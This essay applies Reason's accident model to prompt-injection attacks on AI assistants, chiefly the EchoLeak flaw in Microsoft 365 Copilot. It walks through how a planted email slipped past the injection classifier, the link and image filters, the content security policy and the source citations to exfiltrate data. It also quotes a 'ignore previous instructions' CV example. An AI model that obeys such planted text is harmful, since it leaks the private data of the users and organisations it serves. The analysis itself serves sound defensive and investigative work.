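# Latent conditions and active failures when attackers exploit AI assistants

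## Reason's accident model and prompt injection

James Reason's accident model explains disasters in complex technologies as the result of latent conditions combining with active failures. Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it from the ferry, rail, nuclear and chemical disasters of the 1980s. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in a system, sometimes years before an accident. Active failures are errors or rule violations by the people operating the system at the time. Because such systems have safeguards, neither would normally be enough to cause a disaster, but together they can get past all of the safeguards. Investigators in aviation, medicine and the process industries use the model to look for causes beyond the person who made the last mistake.

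Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and office assistants. An attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and an assistant carries them out when it reads the text during an ordinary task. The attacker can instruct the assistant to collect private data and send it somewhere the attacker can read. This unauthorised transfer is called exfiltration.

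Incidents like this can be described in Reason's terms because they too involve a triggering event, earlier design decisions and safeguards that failed. But Reason was writing about accidents, which nobody involved wants, whereas an attacker who sends a malicious email wants the result.

### Active failures, latent conditions and local triggers

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two ways people contribute to disasters. Active failures are "errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect". They generally belong to front-line operators, such as control-room staff, ships' crews, train drivers and pilots, who work at what safety researchers call the sharp end. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences "may lie dormant for a long time", until they combine with other factors and breach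 the system's defences. They are defined by their presence in the system well before anyone could have recognised an accident in the making. They tend to come from people far from the controls in both time and place, including designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

An active failure requires somebody to have made an error or broken a rule, so a storm or a high tide does not qualify, however directly it contributes to the harm.

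The case for looking past the operators was partly statistical. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance and 33% to deficient design. When Reason examined the human share, he found that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the root causes. Most of the other human causes came from maintenance work or management decisions. The exact percentage should not carry much weight, because it depends on how far back the analysts traced each event. But the count does show that investigators who stop at the control room will miss most of the causes they could find.

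In the 1990 paper, Reason drew the elements of a productive system as planes, one behind another: decision makers, line management, preconditions (such as sound equipment and a skilled workforce), productive activities and, last, defences. An accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" that runs through all of them. *Human error*, published in the British Medical Journal in 2000, presents the planes as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice is now a defence, such as an alarm, a physical barrier, an automatic shutdown, a procedure or an alert member of staff. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid behind it. Harm comes when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through. Active failures open holes that are mostly short-lived, while latent conditions can leave holes that last for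 years.

Reason also compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", which a body carries without falling ill until stress or some toxic agent from outside combines with them. The comparison supports searching for latent failures rather than trying to predict every trigger, because nobody can foresee every outside event that might set off an illness or an accident, but a sufficiently well-informed examiner can look for the pathogens beforehand. Reason wrote that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and would be of no value if latent failures could be identified only in hindsight, one accident at a time.

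The loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise shows how active failures and latent conditions combine. It was a roll-on/roll-off ship, which vehicles board and leave through large doors in the hull. On 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized outside the harbour. The British government's record of the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193, of which the formal investigation had confirmed 188 when it reported in September 1987. Reason attributed the open doors to a "bizarre combination of active failures" by the crew. The crew made these mistakes under conditions they had not chosen. They were overworked and too few, and management was pressing hard to keep a tight schedule for docking at Dover. As Reason read it, the official inquiry found that the people on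 board had inherited a defective system and were not the main cause of the disaster.

The ferry's nose-down position in the water also contributed to the accident, though it was neither a crew error nor a management decision. The bow was low because the tide was unusually high and the docking facilities did not suit the ship, and this brought the open doorway closer to the sea.

Reason's 1990 paper says that latent failures do their damage when they combine with "local triggering factors", which it lists as "active failures, technical faults, atypical system conditions, etc." An active failure is therefore only one kind of local trigger, and an atypical condition can be a trigger without being anyone's mistake. Besides the Herald's trim, Reason cited the unusually low temperature on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, and the electrical tests at Chernobyl just before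 the reactor's annual maintenance shutdown. He added that the state of the system need not even be abnormal to act as a trigger.

The boundary is not perfectly clean. The tide at Zeebrugge was a passing event, but the dock had presumably been unsuitable for some time, and an investigator could reasonably list it among the latent conditions. Reason also did not keep to the wide sense he used in 1990. His 2000 article mentions active failures and local triggers side by side, as if they were separate, and attributes the holes in the defences to active failures and latent conditions alone. Those two terms leave hardly any room for the tide. The 1990 usage is more helpful for analysing an attack because it names the event that completes the sequence without implying that an operator did something wrong.

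Another change in the 2000 article, from "latent failure" to "latent condition", was a clear improvement. The 1990 paper traced these weaknesses chiefly to "fallible decisions" at the top of an organisation, and the word "failure" suggests that somebody failed. In 2000 Reason wrote that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be." Any strategic decision can introduce a pathogen, even one that was sensible given everything known at the time. A company that sets a tight timetable may have good commercial reasons for it and still leave its crews with no slack when something goes wrong. Calling the result a latent condition identifies a weakness that came from an earlier choice, without implying that anyone deserves blame for that choice.

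### How an assistant comes to follow planted text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces the next token, then the one after that. Anything the model is to consider in a reply has to be in that sequence. Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant about the company's parental leave rules. The software around the model starts with the developer's standing instructions, adds the employee's question, then searches mailboxes and shared files for passages that look relevant and adds those too, perhaps along with earlier parts of the conversation. The model receives all this as one continuous text, in which some passages come from the employer, some from the employee and some, possibly, from a stranger who sent an email last week.

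Developers do use tags to mark the parts of a model's input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the tags label each stretch of text with a role: system, user, the model's own output, or the output of a tool such as a web browser. System text has more authority than user text, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are part of the same input as the text they label, and although the model has been trained to give them weight, nothing forces it to.

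Engineers have solved the same problem in older technologies. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could issue commands by whistling into the handset. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection is a closer parallel. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database so that they cannot be executed.

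Language models have no equivalent so far, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. His example is a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. To the recruiter the CV is data, but the model may act on this injected text as an instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system will later process. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters, role labels and written warnings to the model are worth having but are not a hard security boundary.

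David C goes further and maintains that inside a model there is no distinction between data and instructions at all, "only ever 'next token'". He is right that the technology enforces no such distinction, but the claim is too strong as a description of what happens inside the model. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, the same command in two settings. In one, the user asked the model to execute the command, and in the other, to summarise a note that contained it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the model's internal activity alone. To make sure that it was not relying on formatting, they tested it on cases where the pairing of quotation marks with settings was the reverse of that in training. The classifier scored about 0.92 for both models, where 0.5 is guessing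 and 1 is perfect. Another classifier, given only surface features such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

These models internally distinguish commands they should follow from commands they should only read, but they do not always act on the distinction. Yu and colleagues also altered the Qwen model's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data, to see whether its choice of tool changed. Alterations in the earlier layers, where the distinction was already readable, never changed the choice, but alterations a few layers later changed between 82% and 98% of choices. Without any alteration, the model still carried out the attacker's command in 46% of cases on one controlled set.

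Ye and colleagues studied how a model judges where a text comes from. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained classifiers on the resulting internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified it as the role it imitated rather than the role on its label. A command on a web page that sounds like a user's request therefore produces internal activity much like that of a real one. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send data out, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

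The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the commands in Yu and colleagues' classifier test did not pretend to come from anybody, while Ye and colleagues studied text that did. A model may keep track of sources fairly well under ordinary conditions but lose track when somebody writes text to mislead it. If so, ordinary use would rarely expose the weakness.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but the protection still depends on the model's judgment, unlike that of a parameterised query. Products also have weaknesses beyond the model. In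 August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws, since patched, through which Microsoft's Copilot could leak sensitive data. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods of stealing data through Copilot, collectively named ReLeak. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click on anything.

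### How the data gets out

An assistant that follows a planted instruction can leak data only if it has a way to send that data outside, and assistants tend to have several. One that can only display text to its own user may mislead that user, but the attacker learns nothing.

Links and images are the least obvious routes for data to leave. A web address can carry extra text after the page name, and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. An attacker can therefore use injected text to instruct the assistant to find private data, attach it to an address on the attacker's server and include that address in its answer. If the address appears as a link, the data leaves when the user clicks it. If it appears as the source of an image, the user's software may send the data automatically by loading the image. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) explains that EchoLeak,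 a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, relied on such an address. Tools offer more direct routes, because an attacker can instruct an assistant that has them to email the data, submit it in a form or post it to a public site.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three conditions for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to get instructions to the model, and an external channel to get the data out. One connector between AI assistants and the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions. It could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, it had access to private code, and it could create pull requests (proposed changes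 to a project) that exposed what it had read.

Each ingredient is a feature that somebody wanted. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an assistant tools. An assistant that reads email is exposed to untrusted content from the start, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Links and images make answers more useful. Reason wrote in 2000 that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken, and the choice to include these features is close to what he meant. The term "latent condition" fits the ingredients fairly well, because they come from design and configuration choices, they can sit together harmlessly for a long time, and an examiner could find them before any attack.

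The attacker's contribution is harder to classify. It does not fit the definition of an active failure, even though the injected text arrives late and harm may follow within seconds. An active failure is an error or a violation, usually by someone operating the system, and the attacker does not operate the system and has made no error. The component at the sharp end is the assistant, which sent the data, or perhaps the employee who asked about parental leave. A malicious email can also lie unread in a mailbox for weeks, dormant like a latent condition, although no designer or manager put it there. The term "local trigger" is broad enough to include the email, but it also covers the tide at Zeebrugge, and an attacker, unlike a tide, can reword the input and try again after a failed attempt. Which of Reason's terms, if any, fits the attacker's input, and does the choice affect which causes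 investigators look for and which repairs they make?

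## The EchoLeak case in Reason's terms

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have used it to steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security start-up Aim Security, found the flaw and triggered it themselves, and Microsoft said no customers were affected. EchoLeak is a good case for trying out Reason's terms because Aim Labs explained how the attack got past each of Copilot's defences.

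### From discovery to disclosure

Most of the chronology comes from Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss, who spoke to Fortune. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security problems around the flaw in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, dates the final fix to the same month. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its research on 11 June 2025.

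Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. Both ratings and their components are listed in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both raters judged that the attack was simple, needed no account or click, and could expose highly confidential information. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it also judged that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some information. The scores measure how harmful the flaw could have been, so neither is evidence that anyone exploited it.

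Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Neither entry describes how anyone checked. A review from August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), mentions no attack on customers, but it too relies on Microsoft's statement. Microsoft runs the service and holds its logs, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its account.

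### The path from the email to the leak

Ravia (2025) described the attack for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attack starts with an email from any address outside the company. The email contains only text, with no malicious attachment for a virus scanner to find, and it stays in the employee's mailbox.

Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Aim's researchers wrote their email to cover many common workplace subjects so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Once Copilot retrieves the email, the model's input contains both the attacker's instructions and the company's private material.

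The model followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, the request went to a Microsoft service, which forwarded it to the attacker's server. Anything in the model's input could leak this way, including earlier messages in the conversation. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

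The accounts differ on whether the attack required anyone to use Copilot. Gruss told Fortune that Copilot scans a user's email in the background, which suggests that an attack could succeed without this. In Ravia's technical report, Copilot retrieves the email only when somebody asks a question. The technical report is the better source here, and Reddy and Gujral also assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The attack needed no click or mistake by the employee, but it did depend on the employee using Copilot normally.

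### What each defence assumed

Copilot's first defence was a classifier, a separate program that screens text for injected instructions before the model receives it. Its designers relied on an attack's wording to reveal it. Aim's researchers evaded the classifier by writing the email as if its instructions were for the person receiving it. Business email is full of requests, and a classifier that blocked them all would make Copilot useless for email. Ravia blamed a shortage of good training examples. This may be part of the reason, but Aim had not seen the classifier's training data, and more examples may not help much when hostile and legitimate messages look alike.

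The next defence was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, to stop data from leaving through a clicked link. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat page converts into formatted text, links and images. Markdown has more than one link format, and the filter caught the usual one but missed others, which the chat page then turned into working links. Microsoft's design depended on the filter recognising every link format that the page did. Willison wrote that Microsoft had forgotten the less common format. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody outside the company can rule out a later change to the page that the filter's developers did not know about.

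Microsoft also used the same filter to restrict images, and the restriction had the same gap. The consequences were worse because an image loads without a click. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, Copilot's link redaction and image restrictions would be better drawn as one slice than two, since a single wrong assumption about notation opened a hole in both.

Even then, the image had to satisfy the content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. Microsoft used the policy to keep the browser from contacting unknown servers, and it blocked Aim's first attempt to load an image from an attacker's domain. But it protected data only if the approved domains did not forward requests elsewhere. SharePoint and Teams domains were on the list, and each hosted a service that would fetch an outside address on a visitor's behalf. The attack could use the Teams service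 without the victim's help, whereas the SharePoint service required the victim to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The browser's request complied with the policy, and the service then passed the data to the attacker.

Ravia also counted Copilot's source references among the safeguards that failed. Copilot normally lists the documents it used, and a reference to a strange email might have made the employee suspicious. Aim's email contained an instruction not to cite the email, and Copilot followed it. The reference would have come too late to prevent the leak, but it could have helped somebody detect it.

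Microsoft (2025) divides defences against indirect prompt injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as the classifier, make an attack less likely to succeed, while deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, and gives the blocking of image leaks and certain untrusted links as examples. EchoLeak got past both kinds. The link filter and the security policy probably worked as written, but the guarantee covered only the cases their developers had thought of.

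Gruss told Fortune that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". That unpredictability is relevant to the classifier and to the model following the attacker's instructions, but it does not explain why the link filter and the list of domains failed, since both are conventional software that an engineer can test in the usual ways.

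None of these defences kept outside text separate from private files in the model's input. Ravia regarded this as the central problem and coined the term "LLM scope violation" for it, arguing that an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use data from inside it. Willison saw no need for a new term, since models have never been able to take proper account of where text comes from. They disagree more about the name than the facts, and both describe what Reason would call a latent condition, which was present long before Aim sent its email.

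### Earlier warnings

Microsoft had seen parts of this attack before. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described how text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat leak data through an automatically loaded image. He reported this on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him it had fixed the problem. The fix appeared to include a content security policy that allowed images from only four domains.

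Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. On 17 January 2024, Rehberger reported that Copilot could hide data in a link using invisible characters. Microsoft's Security Response Center closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger objected that the flaw would be more serious as part of a longer attack, and on 10 February he demonstrated one. A malicious email made Copilot search for other messages and put their contents into a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft opened an internal case three days after the demonstration. By July the attack no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Rehberger asked how Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so that others could learn from it, but got no answer.

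These reports show that Microsoft knew about image leaks in one product by April 2023 and about email-driven leaks in Copilot by February 2024. Microsoft repaired both flaws, so the reports are not evidence that it ignored the warnings. The kind of policy it introduced for Bing Chat also later blocked Aim's first attempt to use an image. In its July 2025 post, Microsoft wrote that it responds to reports by looking for variants as well as fixing the specific issue. EchoLeak's image route was a variant that remained unfixed. The search may have been too narrow, or the people working on Bing Chat and Copilot may not have shared what they had learned. The published accounts do not show which.

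### The factors and the evidence for them

The table lists the factors that contributed to EchoLeak or might have. "Documented" means that someone who tested the system or dealt with Microsoft has published the fact. "Inferred" means that an analyst has drawn the conclusion from published facts, but nobody has confirmed it. A date that begins with "by" is the latest date the factor could have entered the system.

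| Factor | When it entered the system | Who could have changed it | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot could draw on outside email and private messages together | By February 2024 | Microsoft | Documented by Embrace The Red and Ravia |
| The model had no enforced boundary between instructions and data | When Microsoft built Copilot on a language model | Microsoft and the model's developer, OpenAI, but only in part | Documented for language models in general; how it worked in this case is inferred |
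| The classifier missed instructions addressed to a person | By January 2025 | Microsoft | Documented by Ravia; the shortage of training data is inferred |
| The link and image filter missed some notations | Probably 2024, after the earlier Copilot leak | Microsoft | Gap documented by Ravia; date inferred from Embrace The Red |
| The chat page loaded images automatically | By January 2025; Microsoft knew of the hazard in Bing Chat from April 2023 | Microsoft | Documented by Ravia and Embrace The Red |
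| The security policy approved a long list of domains | By January 2025 | Microsoft | List documented by Ravia; how it grew is inferred |
| A Teams service fetched outside addresses on request | By January 2025 | Microsoft, probably its Teams developers | Service documented by Ravia; who was responsible is inferred |
| Copilot could omit the email from its source references | By January 2025 | Microsoft | Documented by Ravia |
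| Microsoft closed a related report as low severity | 18 January 2024 | Microsoft Security Response Center | Closure documented by Embrace The Red; any effect on EchoLeak is inferred |
| An outside email contained instructions for Copilot | In Aim's tests, by January 2025 | The sender | Documented by Ravia |
| A user asked Copilot an ordinary question | Shortly before the leak | The user, who had no reason to | Documented by Ravia |
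| Deadlines, design reviews and testing before release | Unknown | Microsoft's management | No public evidence; any role would be speculation |

The technical weaknesses in the first eight rows are latent conditions in Reason's sense, and Aim found them before any known attack. Some may have come from decisions that looked reasonable at the time. Reddy and Gujral describe the Teams service as a preview tool, and fetching an outside page is a normal part of producing a preview. The service became a hole in Copilot's defences only because Copilot's security policy trusted the domain it ran on.

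Microsoft could have changed nearly all of these conditions, while its customers could have changed very few. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. However, Microsoft explained in its July 2025 post that customers can label sensitive files and set rules that stop Copilot from summarising them. A company that had applied such rules would have reduced what an attacker could take, but the route would have remained open.

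### How far upstream the record goes

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use, turns Reason's model into categories at four levels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists these as organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. Almost all the public information about EchoLeak concerns the lower levels or the defences, and there is very little about the organisation or its supervision of the work.

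Gruss's interview is the main exception. He considered five months very long for a repair of this kind, and said one reason was the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the vulnerability. This evidence about the organisation suggests that responsibility for the problem was unclear or that teams knew little about it. But it comes from one person outside Microsoft, whose company sells protection against such attacks, and it concerns the response to the report, not how Microsoft came to build Copilot with these weaknesses.

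The low-severity decision of January 2024 is better evidence because Rehberger published the dates, but its significance is uncertain. The report that Microsoft closed covered one technique, not yet a complete attack, and Microsoft opened a case on the complete version within a month. One closed report is not enough to show whether the center routinely assessed flaws one at a time, which would matter because EchoLeak combined several flaws that were much less serious separately.

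The list of approved domains may also reflect how people at Microsoft worked. Ravia's copy has nearly 30 distinct entries, many of them listed twice, while the Bing Chat policy has four. The duplicates do no harm, but they suggest that developers added to the list in stages without anyone reviewing the whole. An automatic tool that merged two lists could also have produced them.

Reason would have looked for the decisions behind the technical weaknesses. Someone at Microsoft decided that Copilot should search email from strangers alongside confidential files. A security reviewer may have objected, or may never have seen the plan. The release date may have left too little time to test the filter against every way of writing a link. The Teams developers may not have known that Copilot's safety depended on their service. The Herald's investigators could document pressures of this kind, but for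 EchoLeak they are only possibilities, and an analyst who presented them as findings would be guessing.

Published information about the repair does little to narrow down the possible latent conditions, although a company's changes often show what it thought was wrong. Microsoft's advisory describes the flaw in one sentence and says the company has fully mitigated it. Its statement to Fortune mentions product updates and further layers of defence, without details. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, and that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming content. If the report about the new options is accurate, Microsoft gave administrators roughly the setting that Aim had found missing. But Reddy and Gujral did not test the product, and they acknowledge that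 they inferred some of their conclusions. More recently, Microsoft (2026) added a screen for injected instructions to its email security service.

Ezell and colleagues' analysis of the case was similarly limited. They could say that Copilot's surrounding software had failed to stop a malicious input and a harmful output, but not how that software worked. They also could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had in some sense identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need Copilot's activity logs, any record of the model's reasoning, and a history of changes to its defences to find out, they wrote. Those records would settle most of the technical questions, but would not include the minutes of a design review or the reasons for a release date.

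The difference from the Herald is partly due to who investigated. A formal inquiry examined the ferry's owners as well as its crew, whereas Aim's researchers could study only the finished product and stopped when they had a working attack. Microsoft's advisory, which was not meant as an accident report, described the vulnerability in one sentence. It refers readers to *Toward greater transparency* (2024), a post in which Microsoft announced that it would publish entries for vulnerabilities in its cloud services. Without that policy, customers might not have received even the one-sentence description, since they had nothing to install.

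## Which event counts as the active failure

EchoLeak's latent conditions are fairly easy to list, but its active failure is harder to identify. Shortly before data could leave, an employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved an outsider's email along with the company's files, and the model followed the email's instructions. Calling any one of these events the active failure puts it in the same category as the crew's mistakes on the Herald, and investigators will then tend to ask about whoever or whatever produced it.

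The attacker's input is the obvious candidate, because nothing would have leaked without it. The argument for choosing it has three premises:

1. An active failure is an error or violation that has an immediate adverse effect.
2. The attacker's input has an immediate adverse effect.
3. The attacker's input is an error or a violation.

If all three are true, the attacker's input is an active failure. Each of them has problems.

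### Testing the argument

The first premise is Reason's 1990 definition, which "generally" associates active failures with front-line operators and so does not exclude outsiders. In 2000, Reason described them more narrowly, as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Although the words in a stranger's email reach the model, the stranger is hardly in direct contact with Copilot in the way a nurse is with a patient.

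Reason later pointed out a bigger difficulty. In his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, he grouped errors and violations as "unsafe acts", which he sometimes also called active failures. Just after the chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he conceded that "unsafe acts" was not a very good label, because only the consequences make an act unsafe. An act can therefore be unsafe without being an error or a violation.

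If an active failure is any act with bad consequences, both the attacker's input and the employee's question qualify, and nobody has to show that either was an error or a violation. Reason mentioned the problem as a limitation of the label, which he kept for precedent and simplicity, and he did not propose a wider definition. A wider definition would be of little use to investigators because it would cover almost everything anyone did shortly before the leak.

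The premise about immediate effect depends on what "input" means. It can mean the attacker sending the email, or the text reaching the model when Copilot retrieves it. The text's arrival has an immediate effect, since the model may produce the leaking answer within seconds. Sending the email does not, because in EchoLeak the email would have done nothing until an employee asked about a subject it covered, perhaps an hour or a month later. But errors and violations are things that people do, and the attacker sent the email. The argument therefore works only if "input" means the arrival in one premise and the sending in the other.

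A defender of the argument could reply that Reason never meant "immediate" to be measured in seconds. The Herald's crew left the doors open before the ship sailed, and it capsized only after leaving the harbour. This reply works for an email that Copilot retrieves the same day, but not for one it retrieves months later.

The email also differs from the active failures in Reason's 2000 article, which open holes in the defences. The Herald's crew created such a hole by leaving the doors open, but most of the holes in Copilot's defences were already there. The email did not weaken the classifier, and the link filter already missed some notations before anyone at Aim tried them. The instruction not to cite the email is an exception, since it disabled a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. Apart from that, the email is more like the hazard that passes through the holes in the Swiss cheese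 diagram than like one of the holes.

The last premise requires an error or a violation. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the Swiss cheese model and its critics, quote Reason's 1990 book, which defines an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. An attacker who gets the data has achieved the intended outcome, so there was no error.

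An attacker can make errors. When Aim's researchers first tried to load an image from an outside domain, Copilot's security policy blocked it, and no harm was done. In Reason's terms that was a mistake, because they carried out the plan correctly but the plan was wrong. On this definition attackers make errors when the defences hold, not when data leaks, but the argument works only if the reverse is true.

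In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason allowed that an action can achieve its local purpose and still be incorrect, as when it is reckless or negligent. A reckless person takes an unjustified risk of a bad outcome, and a negligent person fails to foresee one that a reasonable person would have avoided. Neither word describes somebody who is trying to cause the outcome. If the attacker's input fits anywhere in Reason's scheme, it must be as a violation.

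### Whether Reason's saboteurs include outsiders

A violation breaks a rule, and it is not obvious which rule an outside attacker breaks. The violations that Reason studied were mainly breaches of safety procedures, which organisations write for the people who do the work. An outsider has no duties under an employer's procedures for using Copilot, although data theft is a crime in most countries.

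The attack complied with most of the technical rules it encountered. The mail system accepted the message, and the browser's image request went to an approved domain. This faintly resembles what Reason in 2008 called malicious compliance, or working to rule, but the term does not fit data theft because Reason reserved it for disruption without damage. His example was British train crews who insisted on every break they were due, which left trains scattered around the country at the end of the day. He noted that the crews did not endanger their passengers.

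Sabotage is more promising. *Engineering a Safety Culture* lists it among the small proportion of unsafe acts that deserve punishment, along with substance abuse and reckless rule-breaking. The chapter has a decision tree for judging how blameworthy an unsafe act was. An investigator first asks whether the person intended the action, then whether they intended its consequences. If both answers are yes, the act goes into a category for sabotage, malevolent damage and suicide, and the investigator asks nothing further. Reason thought such acts were probably crimes, which an organisation could not deal with internally.

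For other acts, the investigator asks about drugs and alcohol, and whether the person knowingly broke safe operating procedures. If the person did, the investigator asks whether the procedures were available, intelligible and workable. If the person did not, the investigator asks whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same thing, and whether there were deficiencies in training or selection.

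The two questions about intention aren't restricted to employees, so an outside attacker would fall directly into the sabotage category. But the other questions make sense only for someone the organisation has selected, trained and given procedures to follow. The list of punishable acts comes from a passage about keeping the workforce's trust, in which Reason warned that workers would not find a blanket amnesty credible. He was probably thinking of employees who commit sabotage.

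The 1997 chapter raises another problem for the argument. Reason contrasted sabotage with violations because people who commit violations break a rule deliberately but do not intend the bad consequences, whereas saboteurs intend both. Sabotage would then be an unsafe act without clearly being a violation. But Reason was not consistent. Larouzee and Le Coze include sabotage among the violations when they describe his earlier classification of unsafe acts. The 2008 chapter does the same, since Reason wrote there that people who commit violations do not intend the bad outcomes unless they are "terrorists or saboteurs".

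The 2008 chapter also has the clearest evidence that Reason meant to include outsiders. It divides rule-related behaviour into 12 varieties, including malicious circumvention, in which people break rules to cause damage. His examples range from vandalism, often by boys in their mid-teens, through arson to the attacks on New York and Washington in September 2001 and on London in July 2005. Hardly any of the perpetrators worked for the organisations they attacked.

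The category fits even Reason's own examples poorly. The chapter's table lists it under tasks covered by an appropriate rule or procedure, but a boy who vandalises a railway line is not carrying out a task. Reason put most such acts outside the scope of the book, adding only that hazardous industries could not discount them altogether and that vandalism was still a significant threat on Britain's railways. An analyst can cite this passage to call the attacker's input a violation, but Reason hardly developed the category.

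Reason's account of rule-breaking does not carry over to outsiders. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors accounted for 64% of the variance in rule-breaking: whether people expected to break rules, whether they had the opportunity to work in another way, how highly they rated their own competence, and how well the work had been planned. A rival model, which assumed that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for only 20%. Reason concluded that managers should concentrate on the four factors and could expect only marginal gains from detection and punishment.

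When a ship's crew breaks a rule, this advice helps investigators find latent conditions, such as bad planning or a procedure that nobody can follow in the time available. It doesn't help when the rule-breaker is an outside attacker, because the employer did not plan the attacker's work and cannot make the rules easier for the attacker to follow. Calling the attacker's input a violation may be defensible, but investigators learn very little from doing so.

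### Active failures as outside forces

Another version of the model, from Ron Westrum and Anthony Adamski's 1998 work on organisational factors in aviation safety, avoids these difficulties. According to Wikipedia's *Swiss Cheese model*, they relate Reason's model to Westrum's idea of a "human envelope", which surrounds every complex operation and develops, operates, maintains and evaluates the system. In their version, latent failures are voids in this envelope, and active failures are factors outside it that act to breach it.

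A malicious email is an active failure on this account, whether or not the sender made an error or broke a rule. So is a storm, which Reason would have classed as an atypical condition. A pilot's slip is harder to fit into this account because pilots operate the aircraft and so presumably belong to the envelope, yet their mistakes are the standard example of active failures in Reason's sense. Wikipedia's second-hand summary is too brief to show how Westrum and Adamski dealt with this problem.

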